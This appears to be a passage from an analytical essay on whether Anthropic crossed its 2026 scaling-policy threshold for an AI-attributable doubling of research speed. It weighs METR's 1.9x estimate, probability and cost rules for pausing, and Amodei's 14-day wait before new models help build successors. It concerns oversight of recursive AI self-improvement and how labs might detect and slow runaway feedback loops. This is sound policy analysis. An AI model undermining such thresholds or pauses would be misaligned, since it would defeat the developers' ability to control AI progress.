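Kwa worries about how much research could accelerate before a threshold is reached. If computing power grows eightfold in two years while the researcher speedup climbs to 3.5x, Kwa calculates that research would be moving 5.1 times as fast as at the start. On Greenblatt's weights, 3.5x is the speedup at which AI's help doubles the pace of research. The 5.1 figure somewhat overstates the harm of waiting, because a factor of about 2.5 comes from computing power, which Kwa says is tripling every year anyway.

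In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August document, Mowshowitz argues for acting on a threshold even when the crossing seems harmless, because people in a rush to release a model will always find grounds for not counting a result. Mowshowitz concedes that developers would never agree to a strict rule if they could never loosen it, but argues that changing a rule should require much better evidence when a crossing is imminent.

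In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains that he entered the field because he expected AI to become the most effective way to speed up biomedical research. If he is right, every month of needless pause delays treatments. But Amodei does not conclude that AI should go as fast as possible. He thinks the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

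Those who insist that rivals slow down too, as Anthropic does, usually argue that a lab that pauses alone prevents little of the harm and gives up its lead to others who may be less careful. The cost rule can include this. If one lab's pause would avert only a fifth of the harm from a miss, an R of 10 falls to 2, and the lab should wait until the chance of a doubling is 33% instead of 9%. One reply is that this mostly counts against long pauses, because a lead of several months survives a two-week delay.

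A pause can also target the wrong cause. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration since late 2025 is the same jump that OpenAI got from reasoning models a year earlier, when nobody credited coding agents for it. nostalgebraist does not argue against pausing here, but a pause meant to interrupt a feedback loop would achieve much less if the loop were not yet running. That is a reason to make the first halt temporary, as Davidson proposes.

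### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic faced this kind of decision in 2026 with no trial to inform it. Its evidence was staff surveys, benchmark scores and internal records, none of which ruled out a doubling of AI progress.

METR's review of the February risk report shows how weak that evidence was at the start. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed because other results suggested that the model could not do research by itself in the most important areas. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers. In April, according to Kwa, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI.

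By August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would have been without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of Anthropic's report, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

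METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". If 1.97x had the same standard error as METR's own later estimate, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2x, which a flat "not yet" does not convey.

The choice of indicator also mattered. Mowshowitz's commentary notes that the strongest internal model in the August report, which Anthropic called Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, about a month of progress. But on an internal test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A lab that watched only the index would have missed that 12.5-point gap.

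METR published its own assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main analysis found that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio were nearer 1.3x or 3x. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

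Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1x to 2.9x comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR thought most of these versions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure, 1.4x, for models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later growth look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

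dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the points well. dprkay still thinks the pace is now about double, but guesses that it was nearer 1.5x for much of 2026, and allows that the whole pattern might be noise.

### Reading METR's interval

The rules described earlier give different results for METR's main estimate. The best-estimate and confident rules do not fire, because the estimate is 1.9x and the interval starts at 1.5x, both below 2x. The cannot-rule-out rule fires because the interval reaches 2.8x. Under METR's alternative analyses, the best-estimate rule might or might not fire. That rule is also sensitive to timing. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7x until recent internal models raised it to 1.9x, so one more strong model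 could have pushed it above 2x.

Turning the interval into a probability is more useful. On the log scale it runs from 0.405 to 1.030, which implies a standard error of about 0.16. A bell curve centered on the estimate of 1.9x puts 37% of the probability above 2x. But the interval is not symmetric around that estimate. Its midpoint on the log scale is 2.05x, and a curve centered there puts 56% above 2x. METR's looser range of 1.3x to 3x has a midpoint of 1.97x, which gives 48%. If every speedup was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that progress had doubled was close to one half.

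Few people thought that. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Suppose someone had started with a bell curve centered on 1.22x, the middle of that range, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale. After METR's main result, that person should put the chance of a doubling at 4%. With a wider curve, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance would be 23%. These standard deviations are invented, but they show how much of the remaining disagreement could come from what people believed before November.

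This calculation uses only the benchmark result. The METR team also relied on internal evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and most of them judged that progress had roughly doubled. Readers who trust the team should move their estimate toward one half or above it, though there are some reasons for caution. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

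The cost rule suggests that the exact probability of a doubling matters less than it seems. At 37%, a lab should act if it considers a miss more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. At 56%, it should act if a miss is at least 0.8 times as bad. Anyone who thinks a runaway feedback loop is much worse than a needless delay would act in both cases. At 4%, a miss would have to be about 26 times as bad to justify acting.

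### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra read METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold. That same week, Anthropic had written in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little catastrophic risk. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR found the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

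Part of this dispute depends on the words "observe or expect" in the policy. METR's data alone can't establish that Anthropic had observed a rate of 2x, but a lab whose measured rate had just risen from 1.7x to 1.9x could well expect to pass 2x soon, which favors Cotra's reading. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much. This favors the other side, because METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would lower the ratio.

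The answer also depends on how much of the doubling must come from AI. The July version requires only that a substantial part of it plausibly does, and METR's 80% is easily enough for that. In April, Anthropic had referred to an "AI-attributable doubling", which could mean that AI's contribution alone must double the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, its contribution makes progress about 1.7x as fast. At that share, overall progress would have to reach 2.25x for AI's contribution alone to double the pace, and METR's interval implies only a 14% to 28% chance of that.

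Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the redacted details could help other labs go faster.

### What Anthropic did

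On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using its new frontier models to improve later ones. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that he cited safety concerns, and The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026) added that the delay could grow over time. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

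The waiting period does not depend on any measured speedup, so a lab can apply it without settling whether progress has doubled. It also delays little progress. On dprkay's chart, Anthropic's recent models gain about 29 index points a year, so 14 days of progress is worth about 1.1 points, and the real delay is smaller because researchers keep working with the previous model. The chance of a doubling could be anywhere from 4% to 56%, and across that range the cost rule supports the delay for anyone who thinks a miss is at least 26 times as bad as a lost fortnight. The delay may not slow a feedback loop by much, since the loop would continue after each wait.

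### What a trial could have added

A trial could have tested the claim that AI caused the acceleration, though it could not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the case METR made for its 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher quoted in METR's report preferred an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic also redacted, and another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

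If AI alone made progress about 1.7x as fast, the equal-weights formula implies that researchers were working about 4.3x to 6x as fast, depending on how much of ordinary progress comes from better methods. If the acceleration came mostly from reasoning training, the researcher speedup could have been close to Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55x. A small trial could distinguish between these predictions. With a cutoff of 2.6x, trial B would give the wrong result only about 6% of the time, whether the true speedup was 1.55x or 4.3x.

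A low result would have been more informative than a high one, which would have been more ambiguous because of possible compute bottlenecks. If researchers were only 1.5x as fast, the formula implies a boost to AI progress of about 15%, which is very hard to reconcile with METR's 80%.

The 6% covers only chance error, and the tasks would also have had to represent researchers' whole job. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. A trial that timed last year's kind of work would miss that gain. Recruiting would also have been hard. Anthropic staff reported a 12x speedup in informal Slack polls in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but people who believe that figure will be reluctant to work without AI. Refusals to do so had already weakened METR's later trial.

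A waiting period could avoid some of this. For two weeks, the lab does not use the new model to help build its successor, which leaves time for a one-week trial. The lab could copy METR's pilot and randomly assign staff to the new model or the previous one, on set tasks that do not feed into the next training run. If staff worked 1.5x as fast with the new model as with the old one, the lab would know before using it to build its successor, and could extend the wait.
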